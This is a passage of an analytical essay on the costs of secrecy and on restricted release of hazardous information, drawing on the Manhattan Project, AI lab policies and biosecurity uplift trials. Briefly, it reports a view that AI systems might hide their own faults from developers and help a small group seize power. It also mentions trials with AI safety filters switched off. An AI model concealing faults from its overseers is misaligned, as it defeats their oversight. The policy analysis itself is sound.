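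Keeping everyone quiet still took constant policing. The project's official history, quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *A Secrecy Sieve*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaks from September 1943 onwards. Officials also took action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material.

Keeping workers ignorant could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled visiting Oak Ridge and finding that workers were storing uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction. Nobody had told them how uranium behaved, because that would have revealed something about the bomb. The army let them be told after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise.

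When President Truman announced the Hiroshima raid on 6 August 1945, Americans were astonished to learn of a secret industry about the size of carmaking, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Three days later the army was advertising the bomb as the "best-kept secret". Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, considers that description too generous, even ignoring the spies, because newspapers had printed leaks and many Washington politicians and journalists knew that the army was working on an atomic weapon.

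Secrecy also seems to have worked against Germany, the enemy the project was racing. British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard about Hiroshima, and they sounded so surprised that some of them suspected the news was propaganda. Wellerstein attributes much of this to luck, because anyone who thought to look could find signs of the project, as Flerov did in his library.

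### What the Soviet spies took

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had also meant to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, but he failed almost completely. The Soviet spy ring heard of the project before the FBI did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Stalin reportedly knew about it long before Truman did.

The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, Fuchs passed on a sketch of the American bomb with its main dimensions and an account of implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. He confessed only in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025)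 notes that four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, and that the case influenced his next decision about it.

Like Fuchs, Ted Hall and David Greenglass spied at Los Alamos, according to a Los Alamos paper, *Oscar Seborer*. Historians did not identify Seborer as a fourth spy until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

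If about 2,000 people worked at Los Alamos for two and a half years, the four spies amount to roughly one leaker a year for every 1,250 people, eight times the rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier. Wellerstein's figure of 2,000 leaves out soldiers, and Greenglass was one, so the true rate may be half that or less. But other spies may never have been found. At a rate of 1 in 1,250, a group that wanted a 90% chance of keeping a secret for four years could have no more than about 33 members, too few to have built an atomic bomb in the 1940s.

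Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Carnegie Quarterly reports that it could probably have done so by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, which would mean the spies saved two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates of about two years. Wellerstein leans towards thinking they saved almost no time, though he calls this a guess. He thinks the date depended mainly on money, industry and uranium ore, which the Soviet Union lacked at first and spies could not supply.

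The Soviet government also used the secrets badly. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make his country waste money, and the leadership hurried only after Hiroshima. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested ideas in meetings and seminars and let them do the research. Still, he wrote that espionage had let them skip many laborious stages. Once Stalin gave him unlimited resources, he followed the Manhattan Project's route, according to The New York Review of Books. The higher estimates therefore seem more plausible than Wellerstein's guess, but we can't know how the Soviet programme would have gone without Fuchs.

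### The Franck Report's forecast

Seven of the project's own scientists, at its Chicago laboratory, did not expect the secret to last. In June 1945, five weeks before the first test, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned the US government in *The Franck Report* that it was "foolish to hope" secrecy could protect the country for more than a few years.

The Franck Report argued that physicists everywhere already knew the basic facts. Russian scientists had understood them in 1940 and could retrace the Americans' steps even if the United States hid everything it could. In peacetime, the Manhattan Project's scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. The United States also could not corner the uranium supply, since a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. Project officials were so angry about the report that they blacked out sentences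 in every copy.

Franck and colleagues guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the head start. The Soviet Union took four, but it had help from spies the committee knew nothing about. If it would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without them, the committee underestimated how long a well-kept secret could have lasted.

The committee's main hope was an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. To make one more likely, it suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It favoured delaying the bomb's first appearance only if control seemed out of reach, because rivals would be more reluctant to join an arms race while they were unsure whether such a weapon worked. Without an agreement, the country would need its head start to move people and factories out of the big cities. *The Acheson-Lilienthal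 Report*, an American plan for international control from 1946, likewise accepted that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear". By August 1949, the United States had kept its monopoly for four years but had neither secured an agreement nor moved people and factories out of the big cities.

### Errors that nobody outside can catch

Wellerstein later wrote a full history of American nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021). He has never held a security clearance and admits in the book, as quoted in Inference, that this "leaves many additional gaps in the story". His earlier essay listed eight stories about the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Only one is favourable, that the secrecy was essential; the others include that it was ineffective, undemocratic and absurd.

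Scientists complain most that secrecy lets mistakes go unnoticed. A classified report may reach only a few readers, none of them expert enough to spot its errors. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a guide for American officials who classify documents, suggests that such errors may be among the most damaging results of secrecy. The need-to-know rule makes them more likely, because it can stop two scientists with the same clearance in the same organisation from discussing a problem. One group may then try an approach that another has already found doesn't work. Withholding the toxin sequence in 2013 did similar harm on a small scale.

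Quist relies mostly on the testimony of experienced scientists and officials, and gives few measurements. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since it solved extremely hard problems in about three years. But Los Alamos had gathered many of the world's best physicists, and its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on letting them discuss one another's work. These discussions made up for much of the outside criticism they could not get, though they also gave Fuchs more information to steal.

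Secret projects usually find it harder to recruit capable people in peacetime than in wartime. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme after the war, complained in 1949 that scientists stayed away because they expected not to be able to publish. A Defense Department report found in 1970 that laboratories doing highly classified work had increasing trouble recruiting the most capable people.

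Secrecy does more harm the longer it lasts. In 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised the government on which wartime science to release. The committee thought there were probably good reasons to keep much of this science secret if war was likely within five or ten years, but that doing so would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. Quist also records a reply by the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner that a country will struggle to stay ahead of a rival that learns everything it knows and shares nothing in return. Their point is fair, but it is strongest when secrecy keeps the rival from learning.

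### Officials and voters in the dark

Secrecy can leave a government's own planners uninformed. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* reports that senior officials in Truman's administration, outside the Atomic Energy Commission, did not know how many atomic bombs their country had. Soviet leaders had a better idea because Fuchs had told them that the Americans had only a handful. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947.

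In the 1950s Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, drew up its war plans with little outside scrutiny. Analysts at the RAND Corporation thought its strategy unsound, but the command did not share its intelligence with them and could dismiss their objections. The arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000 by 1960, far more than President Eisenhower's policy of retaliation required. The essay attributes this excess to the division of knowledge between the two groups. Rivalry between the armed services must have contributed too, and RAND might still have lost the argument had it been better informed.

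Secrecy left voters less informed than officials. In the 1960 presidential election, John Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had gathered evidence against this, but his opponent, Richard Nixon, could not reveal it. Kennedy won very narrowly. Quist thinks secrecy may have affected the result, though no one can know whether it did.

The few people who know a secret can also use secrecy to avoid being questioned. *Secrecy and the Right to Know* (Halperin and Hoffman, 1976) gives the example of American nuclear weapons in Europe. The government admitted to having more than 7,000 there but would not name the countries. Soviet satellites could usually spot the special storage sites, so the public knew less than the adversary did, as with the Manhattan Project. The secrecy mainly prevented debate in the United States and the host countries.

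Secrecy could also harm individuals, who can hardly defend themselves when both the accusation and the evidence are secret. Wellerstein describes how Groves acted on weak suspicions about Rossi Lomanitz, one of Oppenheimer's students, by cancelling his exemption from military service and having him sent to the Pacific.

### Higher fences around narrower areas

Defenders of secrecy can answer many of these complaints by keeping fewer secrets. The Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness* records a November 1999 meeting at Harvard, where officials, scientists and critics discussed security at the American nuclear laboratories after allegations of Chinese spying. Many participants favoured "higher fences around narrower areas", meaning guarding the most dangerous information more strictly and releasing much of the rest.

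The government was then doing nearly the reverse. Congress had ordered officials to recheck thousands of documents more than 25 years old, and new restrictions covered laboratories that did no classified work. Participants feared that these measures wasted security staff's time on trivial papers and drove good scientists away. A few months later, two computer hard drives with details of nuclear weapon designs temporarily went missing at Los Alamos. The workshop's organisers saw this as support for their view, although the same loss could happen at a laboratory with very few secrets.

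Halperin and Hoffman had already proposed presuming secrecy for a few mostly technical subjects, such as advanced weapon designs, codes, the identities of spies and the details of military plans. They would have automatically made public anything that Congress and the public needed to decide on war. To keep anything else secret, officials would have had to show that the harm of releasing it clearly outweighed its value for debate.

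Keeping only narrow technical details secret would reduce most of the costs, because planners and voters rarely need the dimensions of a bomb. This is harder to do in new science, where nobody yet knows which results are dangerous. Old information can also become useful to someone new. According to the workshop report, Iraq used technologies and documents dating from the Manhattan Project in its secret weapons programme. Narrow restrictions also don't stop leaks by people with authorised access. Fuchs worked on the bomb's design, so he would have had access under even the narrowest restrictions.

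### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on making very capable AI safe, tried a much broader restriction. It announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained that ideas for making AI safer might also help people make it more powerful, and that it was hard to tell in advance which would.

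Soares gave another reason that has little to do with leaks. Researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought in case they came up with something dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where they knew nothing would get out. They could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

He expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to hire people and judge their work, get useful criticism and persuade donors that it deserved money. He also admitted that the longer MIRI kept a result secret, the more likely someone else was to find it independently. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy would at least generate data about what happens when a research organisation keeps its work secret.

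MIRI's secret research produced very little. In December 2020, *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". The project had looked for a new foundation for AI that people could reliably direct, but MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Because the work was secret, outsiders could not help him decide, and another group could repeat the same mistakes without knowing it.

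Plenty of open research on the same problem also made slow progress, so it would be unfair to blame the failure on secrecy. MIRI changed direction in 2023, and MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought nobody was likely to solve the technical problem in time. The secrecy policy is also a poor test of whether secrets can be kept, because although no serious leak seems to have come to light, few people had much reason to steal unfinished theory.

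### Conjecture's three tiers

Conjecture, an AI company in London, published more detailed rules in Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). They covered information that could speed up the development of very capable AI, including the mere fact that the company was interested in a known technique. Each project belonged to one of three tiers:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know, and they must also keep quiet about anything related to the project.
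- **Private:** named groups may know, such as the whole company or another safety organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know, though staff should still use discretion.

The company justified the lists with a version of the leak formula. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The percentages were illustrations, but even the most optimistic one implies a 1% chance that each person leaks. That is a hundred times the yearly rate assumed earlier, though Conjecture did not say what period its percentages covered.

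Most of the practical advice was about avoiding carelessness. Staff should discuss secrets aloud instead of writing them down, remember that shared documents keep deleted text in their history, and not boast to romantic partners. The chief executive settled disputes and was the one person with access to every secret. The company recognised that secrecy could isolate people whose friends were mostly colleagues, and that someone under stress was more likely to talk. It considered adding a trusted friend to a secret group for emotional support, although the friend could also leak the secret.

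Conjecture told staff to use the private tier sparingly because it was clearer to make information either secret or public. When a group is vaguely defined, people are unsure whom they may talk to. The leak argument reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Conjecture also let anyone start a project as secret and usually approved the choice, which encourages the overclassification that the Harvard workshop complained about. The policy was meant to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later rules, so it would have done little to stop someone like Fuchs.

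### Kokotajlo's case against training AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) that near-total secrecy would be a terrible way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He used the term to mean AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies had new abilities for three to nine months before announcing them. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, for fear of competitors, public anger and being shut down. Secrecy would be easier if AI did most of the research, because the company would need to tell fewer people. Even at the leak rate estimated for Los Alamos, three dozen people would have only about a 2% chance of producing a leaker within nine months, though hackers could still break in.

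A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought they would probably get it wrong. Some faults could lead an AI to hide them from its developers, and in a capable enough system one such failure could be catastrophic. If the system turned out to be safe, the same small group would control something that could help them seize power.

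He once favoured secrecy because he feared that openness would speed up a race between developers. He changed his mind after concluding that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out whatever the American public knew. He pointed out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

The comparison is weaker for other rivals. A smaller American company probably has no spies as good as Stalin's, and it could learn from published results which lines of research were worth pursuing. Kokotajlo accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner under openness, but thought that companies and governments would exaggerate this drawback.

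His alternative to secrecy was a large restricted release rather than full publication. The public would learn what the best systems could do and read the developer's case for their safety. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to models still in internal use, while the developer kept the weights secure. At the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of ten thousand researchers misuses or shares their access within a year is 63%. But the developer could cut that person off, and thousands of others would be looking for faults that a few dozen insiders had missed.

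In 2026, AI companies were holding back both models and findings, and outsiders could check some of these much better than others. Anthropic's partners and the UK's AI Security Institute could test Mythos, but most academic cryptographers could only guess at the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding. Nobody has published a full list of what the companies are withholding, so the public cannot tell which case is more typical.

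## When a leak does more harm than publication

Near-total secrecy is very burdensome, and publication gives the secret away at once, so a holder might reasonably want something in between. The leak argument rules this out only if a leak does at least as much harm as publication. That premise is easy to accept without much thought, because either way the secret reaches people who could misuse it.

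### Thieves and defenders

The best reason to think a leak does more harm than publication is that restrictions bind only the people who respect them. A thief ignores a confidentiality agreement, while an honest engineer who isn't given the information goes without it. After a leak, attackers can therefore have the secret while most defenders still don't, whereas publication at least informs both on the same day.

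Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials for *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010). One local official often could not get the details needed for emergency planning, but thought their absence "would not discourage a terrorist". An official from industry expected terrorists and criminals to find the information anyway, while agencies with few resources would not search as hard.

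Defenders may keep obeying the restriction even after a leak lets everyone else read the secret. When WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees who lacked authorisation not to look at them, because the cables were still officially classified.

An attack that nobody expects may also do more damage than a familiar one, because companies that haven't heard of a flaw can't look for intruders using it or take the affected system offline. Many PHP users took their systems offline in October 2026, after a flaw became public.

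Supporters of restricted release can reply that the delay before a leak is valuable, that a leak may reach only a few people, and that reading a method does not give someone the practical skill to carry it out.

### Months of exposure

A simple model shows what a delay is worth. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Outsiders get the secret at a constant loss rate of *r* per month, whether by leak or by independent discovery, and insiders need *m* months to protect everyone. By month *t*, outsiders have the secret with a chance of 1 − e^(−*rt*). Adding up this chance over the *m* months of repair gives the expected months of exposure, meaning the time when attackers have the secret and people still lack protection:

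*m* − (1 − e^(−*rm*))/*r*

If insiders need six months to finish the repair and *r* is 0.1, expected exposure under restricted release is about 1.5 months. Suppose publication would bring in more helpers and cut the repair to four months. It would also inform attackers immediately, so exposure would last the full four months. Restricted release leads to longer expected exposure only when *r* is above about 0.47, meaning outsiders get the secret in less than about two months on average.

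The same formula works for a hazard with no defence if *m* is the period the holder cares about, such as 60 months.

| Policy | Average time until loss | Exposure with a possible repair | Exposure with no defence, over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, *r* = 0.01 | 100 months | 0.2 months | 15 months |
| Restricted, *r* = 0.1 | 10 months | 1.5 months | 50 months |
| Restricted, *r* = 0.47 | 2.1 months | 4 months | 58 months |
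| Restricted, *r* = 1 | 1 month | 5 months | 59 months |
| Publication | None | 4 months | 60 months |

Real loss rates fall above and below 0.47 a month. If other people have a 20% chance of rediscovering a software flaw within a year, that adds about 0.02 a month to the loss rate. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in a week, which suggests a rate of about 4 a month, though a single leak is weak evidence for any rate.

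When there is no defence, publication is always the worst policy in this model, but restricted release is not the best. If sharing the secret raises *r* from 0.01 to 0.1, it shortens the period of safety by 35 months, and the recipients cannot repair anything to offset this. The leak argument is then correct that near-total secrecy is better than restricted release, but incorrect that publication is the other sensible choice.

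### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody reacts to a leak. But a holder who notices one can publish at once, so everybody joins the repair. In the example, work that would take insiders three more months would then take two. If the holder always did this, expected exposure at *r* = 0.1 would fall from 1.5 months to one. Even a leak on the first day would cause only four months of exposure, the same as publication. So in this model, restricted release can be worse than publication only when leaks go unnoticed.

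Unfortunately, many leaks go undetected. Peter Swire, a legal scholar who later wrote about the half-life of secrets, had argued that digital and physical security do not differ in principle. The security specialist Dave Aitel (2004) replied, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and added that Swire would know if someone had stolen his chair. If a month of unsuspected attacks does twice as much damage as a month of attacks that everyone is watching for, the break-even loss rate falls from 0.47 to about 0.15, or an average of seven months until loss.

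The number of attackers matters too. Restricted release is better at any loss rate if the people who get the leak can do less than two thirds of the monthly damage that all the world's attackers could do after publication, because six months of the smaller damage is then less than four months of the larger. The hobbyists who reached Anthropic's Mythos model were far below that threshold, but a foreign intelligence service might be above it.

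The formula also assumes that insiders can protect everyone, which is rarely true. Suppose they can protect 80% of systems, while the owners of the rest must wait for publication in month six and then need four more months to protect theirs. At *r* = 0.1, those owners face about 5.5 months of exposure, compared with four if the holder had published at the start, so they can reasonably complain that the restriction hurt them. But the average across all systems is only 2.3 months, and restricted release results in less average exposure than immediate publication until it leaves out about 63% of systems.

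A constant loss rate is another simplification, since the PHP flaw was much easier to find once people had heard a rumour about where to look. The model also covers only exposure to attack and leaves out the wider benefits of openness for science and public debate. Shevlane and Dafoe leave these benefits out too, but warn that they might justify a publication even if it makes misuse more likely.

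### Swire's four cases

Most published models of disclosure ignore timing but go further into who gains. In 2004 Swire asked why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he judged a disclosure by how far it helps attackers and how far it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

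| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Restricted release is most tempting in the information-sharing case, where disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders. Swire thought secrecy suits an army because the army can reliably identify its own people and order them to improve their defences. Disclosure becomes more useful when many outsiders depend on a system and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make them act.

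Swire explained the difference between computers and armies by arguing that secrecy protects best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch the first soldiers who walk into it, but the survivors will tell others where it is. Attackers can test a firewall or a copy of a program thousands of times at almost no cost and learn from each attempt, so a secret defence does not stay secret for long. This reasoning applies less to hazardous biology. Finding out which mutations make a virus more contagious takes slow, expensive experiments, so a secret that outsiders can discover only that way should last longer.

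The model uses a variable for how much attackers learn from each attempt, but Swire rated such variables only as high or low. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objected that this amount is harder to estimate than he allowed, and that a defender who underestimates it will wrongly expect a secret to last for weeks. Attackers also need only enough information to start experimenting, and nobody knows how efficiently they trade it among themselves. Swire agreed that the amount was often hard to estimate, and added that if attackers can manage with partial information, there is less reason to withhold the rest.

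Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to the article's claim that disclosure "cannot both help and hurt security", because it assumed that people who disclose something disclose every detail. The American warning in December 2026 about weak cryptography supports him, since the agencies told everyone which systems to adopt without publishing the attack.

### Shapiro and Siegel on terrorism

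Shapiro and Siegel asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In one of their models, the government searches for weaknesses to repair while a terrorist group searches for weaknesses to attack. General information, such as data on how a power grid works, speeds up both searches. If the terrorists search longer, they might find a better target, but the government will have repaired more weaknesses. If the government searches much faster than they do, the terrorists do best to attack early and will seldom hit the most valuable targets. Releasing information can then reduce the expected damage even though it helps the terrorists.

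Their other model concerns a weakness that the government already knows about. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that terrorists also know about it, and that an attack by terrorists who know would succeed 60% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack is then 30%. If publication ensures that terrorists know but prompts repairs that cut their success rate to 20%, the overall chance falls to 20%. But if there was only a 10% chance that they knew, publication raises the overall chance from 6% to 20%. The decision therefore depends on how obvious the weakness is and how much publicity would improve the defence. For example, anyone can see tankers of dangerous chemicals passing through Washington by rail, so discussing the danger tells terrorists little.

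Shapiro and Siegel also explain that sharing information with a chosen few often fails because officials don't know which experts could help or what those experts need. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used published figures on fingerprint readers to show that known terrorists could exploit a weakness in the American border system, and they suggested a fix that the government later adopted. The system's managers had never thought of the problem, so they would not have known whom to consult.

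Selective sharing is easier when officials have found a specific weakness, because they can tell the owner. But the owner may do nothing. In 2003 the American nuclear regulator left some weapons that appeared in intelligence assessments off the list of threats that power stations had to withstand, because the industry thought the defences too expensive. Electricity companies only began to take spare transformers seriously after many articles had pointed out how long replacements would take, and a confidential warning cannot create that kind of public pressure.

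Officials also have a reason to keep too much secret. More than half of those surveyed thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it, whereas few people would ever learn that secrecy had left a target unprotected. Two thirds said that secrecy had increased since 2000, and 60% said that the changes had left society no safer from terrorism or had made it less safe. The respondents had all chosen to take the same advanced course in homeland security, and their opinions don't show whether the secrecy stopped any attacks.

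The conclusion in favour of openness depends on terrorists being much worse at analysis than everyone else combined. *Protecting Sensitive Information* calls for more restraint in what people publish, and treats it as almost certain that adversaries are ready to exploit open sources. Shapiro and Siegel themselves mention a chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after finding a formula in a chemistry magazine. Their assumption was reasonable for most terrorist groups in 2010, but it never applied to hostile states, and it is weaker now that a small group can ask an AI model to analyse what it reads.

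### Which hazards have a repair

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security without checking whether the two fields were alike. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and users can receive the fix automatically over the internet. Other people would probably have found the flaw anyway. These conditions favour disclosure, but they may not hold in other fields.

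Their best example is from 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the customs of computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair.

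AI can exploit habits that are even harder to change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the system and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research is more likely to harm security on balance than publishing software flaws is.

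"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" was published in 2020, before AI models could find large numbers of flaws in other people's software. Those flaws can be patched, so a restricted release of Mythos could give defenders time to fix them. Restricting a voice-imitation model to a few companies would do less good if nobody had a defence to build.

They also rejected the common excuse that a researcher may as well publish because someone else soon will. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes. They suggested that researchers instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. In the exposure model, part of the loss rate comes from other researchers' publications, so a field that agreed on restraint could lower it. Agreement is much harder when some of the researchers work for rival governments.

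### Practical skill

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. A beginner can read in a protocol that cells must be kept free of contamination, but needs practice to do this reliably. Many people therefore expect a leaked method to be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

Even if that is true, the need for skill protects people after publication as well as after a leak. Suppose attackers in the earlier example need three months of practice before they can use the secret. Exposure under publication falls from four months to one, and under restricted release with *r* = 0.1 it falls from 1.5 months to 0.4. If they need five months, publication does no harm, because everyone has protection after four, while restricted release still leaves a small risk. So the need for skill is sometimes an argument for publishing.

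The leak argument favours restricted release mainly when few people get the leak. If one reader in 1,000 has the skill to use a method, the chance that at least one of five random recipients can use it is about 0.5%. If 10,000 people read it in a journal, at least one of them almost certainly can. But a spy does not pass a secret to random people, and may well be stealing it for a laboratory waiting to use it.

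Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think that others rely too much on this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they object to treating all laboratory skills as equally hard to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure or recognise common failures in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest ways to misuse biology need only the basic skills.

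They support this by noting that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students enter a genetic engineering competition every year. This shows that ordinary people can learn the skills, but most of these students had teachers and a working laboratory, so it is weaker evidence about somebody learning alone and in secret.

### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

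AI models might supply some of the missing advice. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. It was unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do anything new in the laboratory.

Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran the largest public trial of this between June and August 2025. It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They worked with a harmless virus, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters switched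 off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with it succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although chance could explain the difference. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner and got further through most procedures. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

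Specialists had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the main tasks.

Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in its summary. A pilot at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a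 real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared beginners with and without AI, but it had at most ten participants, too few to settle the matter.

In November 2026 a new analysis of the Active Site trial suggested that laboratory work was less of an obstacle than the low success rates had implied. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then join them in the laboratory. The original figures suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen correctly and only 12 had then succeeded, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. The success rate for the practical work was therefore up to 41%, about twice what the original figures suggested.

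Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. Nobody can know whether people who chose the wrong DNA would have managed the practical work if they had chosen correctly. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, so it would be unwise to rely on it as evidence that beginners still get little help.

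Beginners gain more when all the work is on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts also tried. A critique, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy was low, at about 17% with AI and 5% without. But the models alone often did better than beginners using them, so people who learn to use AI well could gain more.

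AI can also operate specialised software for a beginner. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, tested seven models that could use such tools. Many chose suitable software about 80% of the time when the question was simple, but did worse when the question was part of a realistic project. Most could not run the software correctly every time. The closed models often refused questions that looked dangerous, which gives some protection as long as attackers do not have a capable model without such limits.

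Expert judgement still seems to be difficult for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading models the records of 20 real research projects and asked each what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) likewise describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

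A leaked method is therefore still less useful to an untrained person than to a trained one, but the difference is probably shrinking, starting with the parts of the work done on a computer. The need for skill offers no protection against people who already have it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for biological research with worrying uses. Skilled people are in the Goldilocks zone if they can carry out a dangerous method but would not have discovered it themselves, and a leak would give them that method.

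## How restricted releases are designed to delay and limit leaks

Holders who want to share a secret with a few defenders try to give each of them as little as possible to leak, and to detect leaks quickly. These measures don't stop outsiders from discovering the secret themselves, so they can lower only part of the loss rate.

### Using a model without holding a copy

Toby Shevlane named the most effective of these measures "structured access." Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that a trained AI model is both information and a tool, so a developer can keep the information private and let others use only the tool.

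Restricted release takes two kinds of control. The first kind, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or turn away people who want it for the wrong purpose. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed uses such as keyword extraction, banned uses such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. The second kind stops users from altering or copying the model, since anyone who could retrain it could remove the refusals.

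Shevlane thinks that publishing only part of a model works much worse, because there is no "sweet spot" where people know enough to do good but not harm. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by leaving out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users found substitute code online and could use the model fully, while others couldn't use it at all. The argument applies best to general tools, because the study of AI-designed proteins shows that the useful and dangerous parts of a research result can sometimes be separate.

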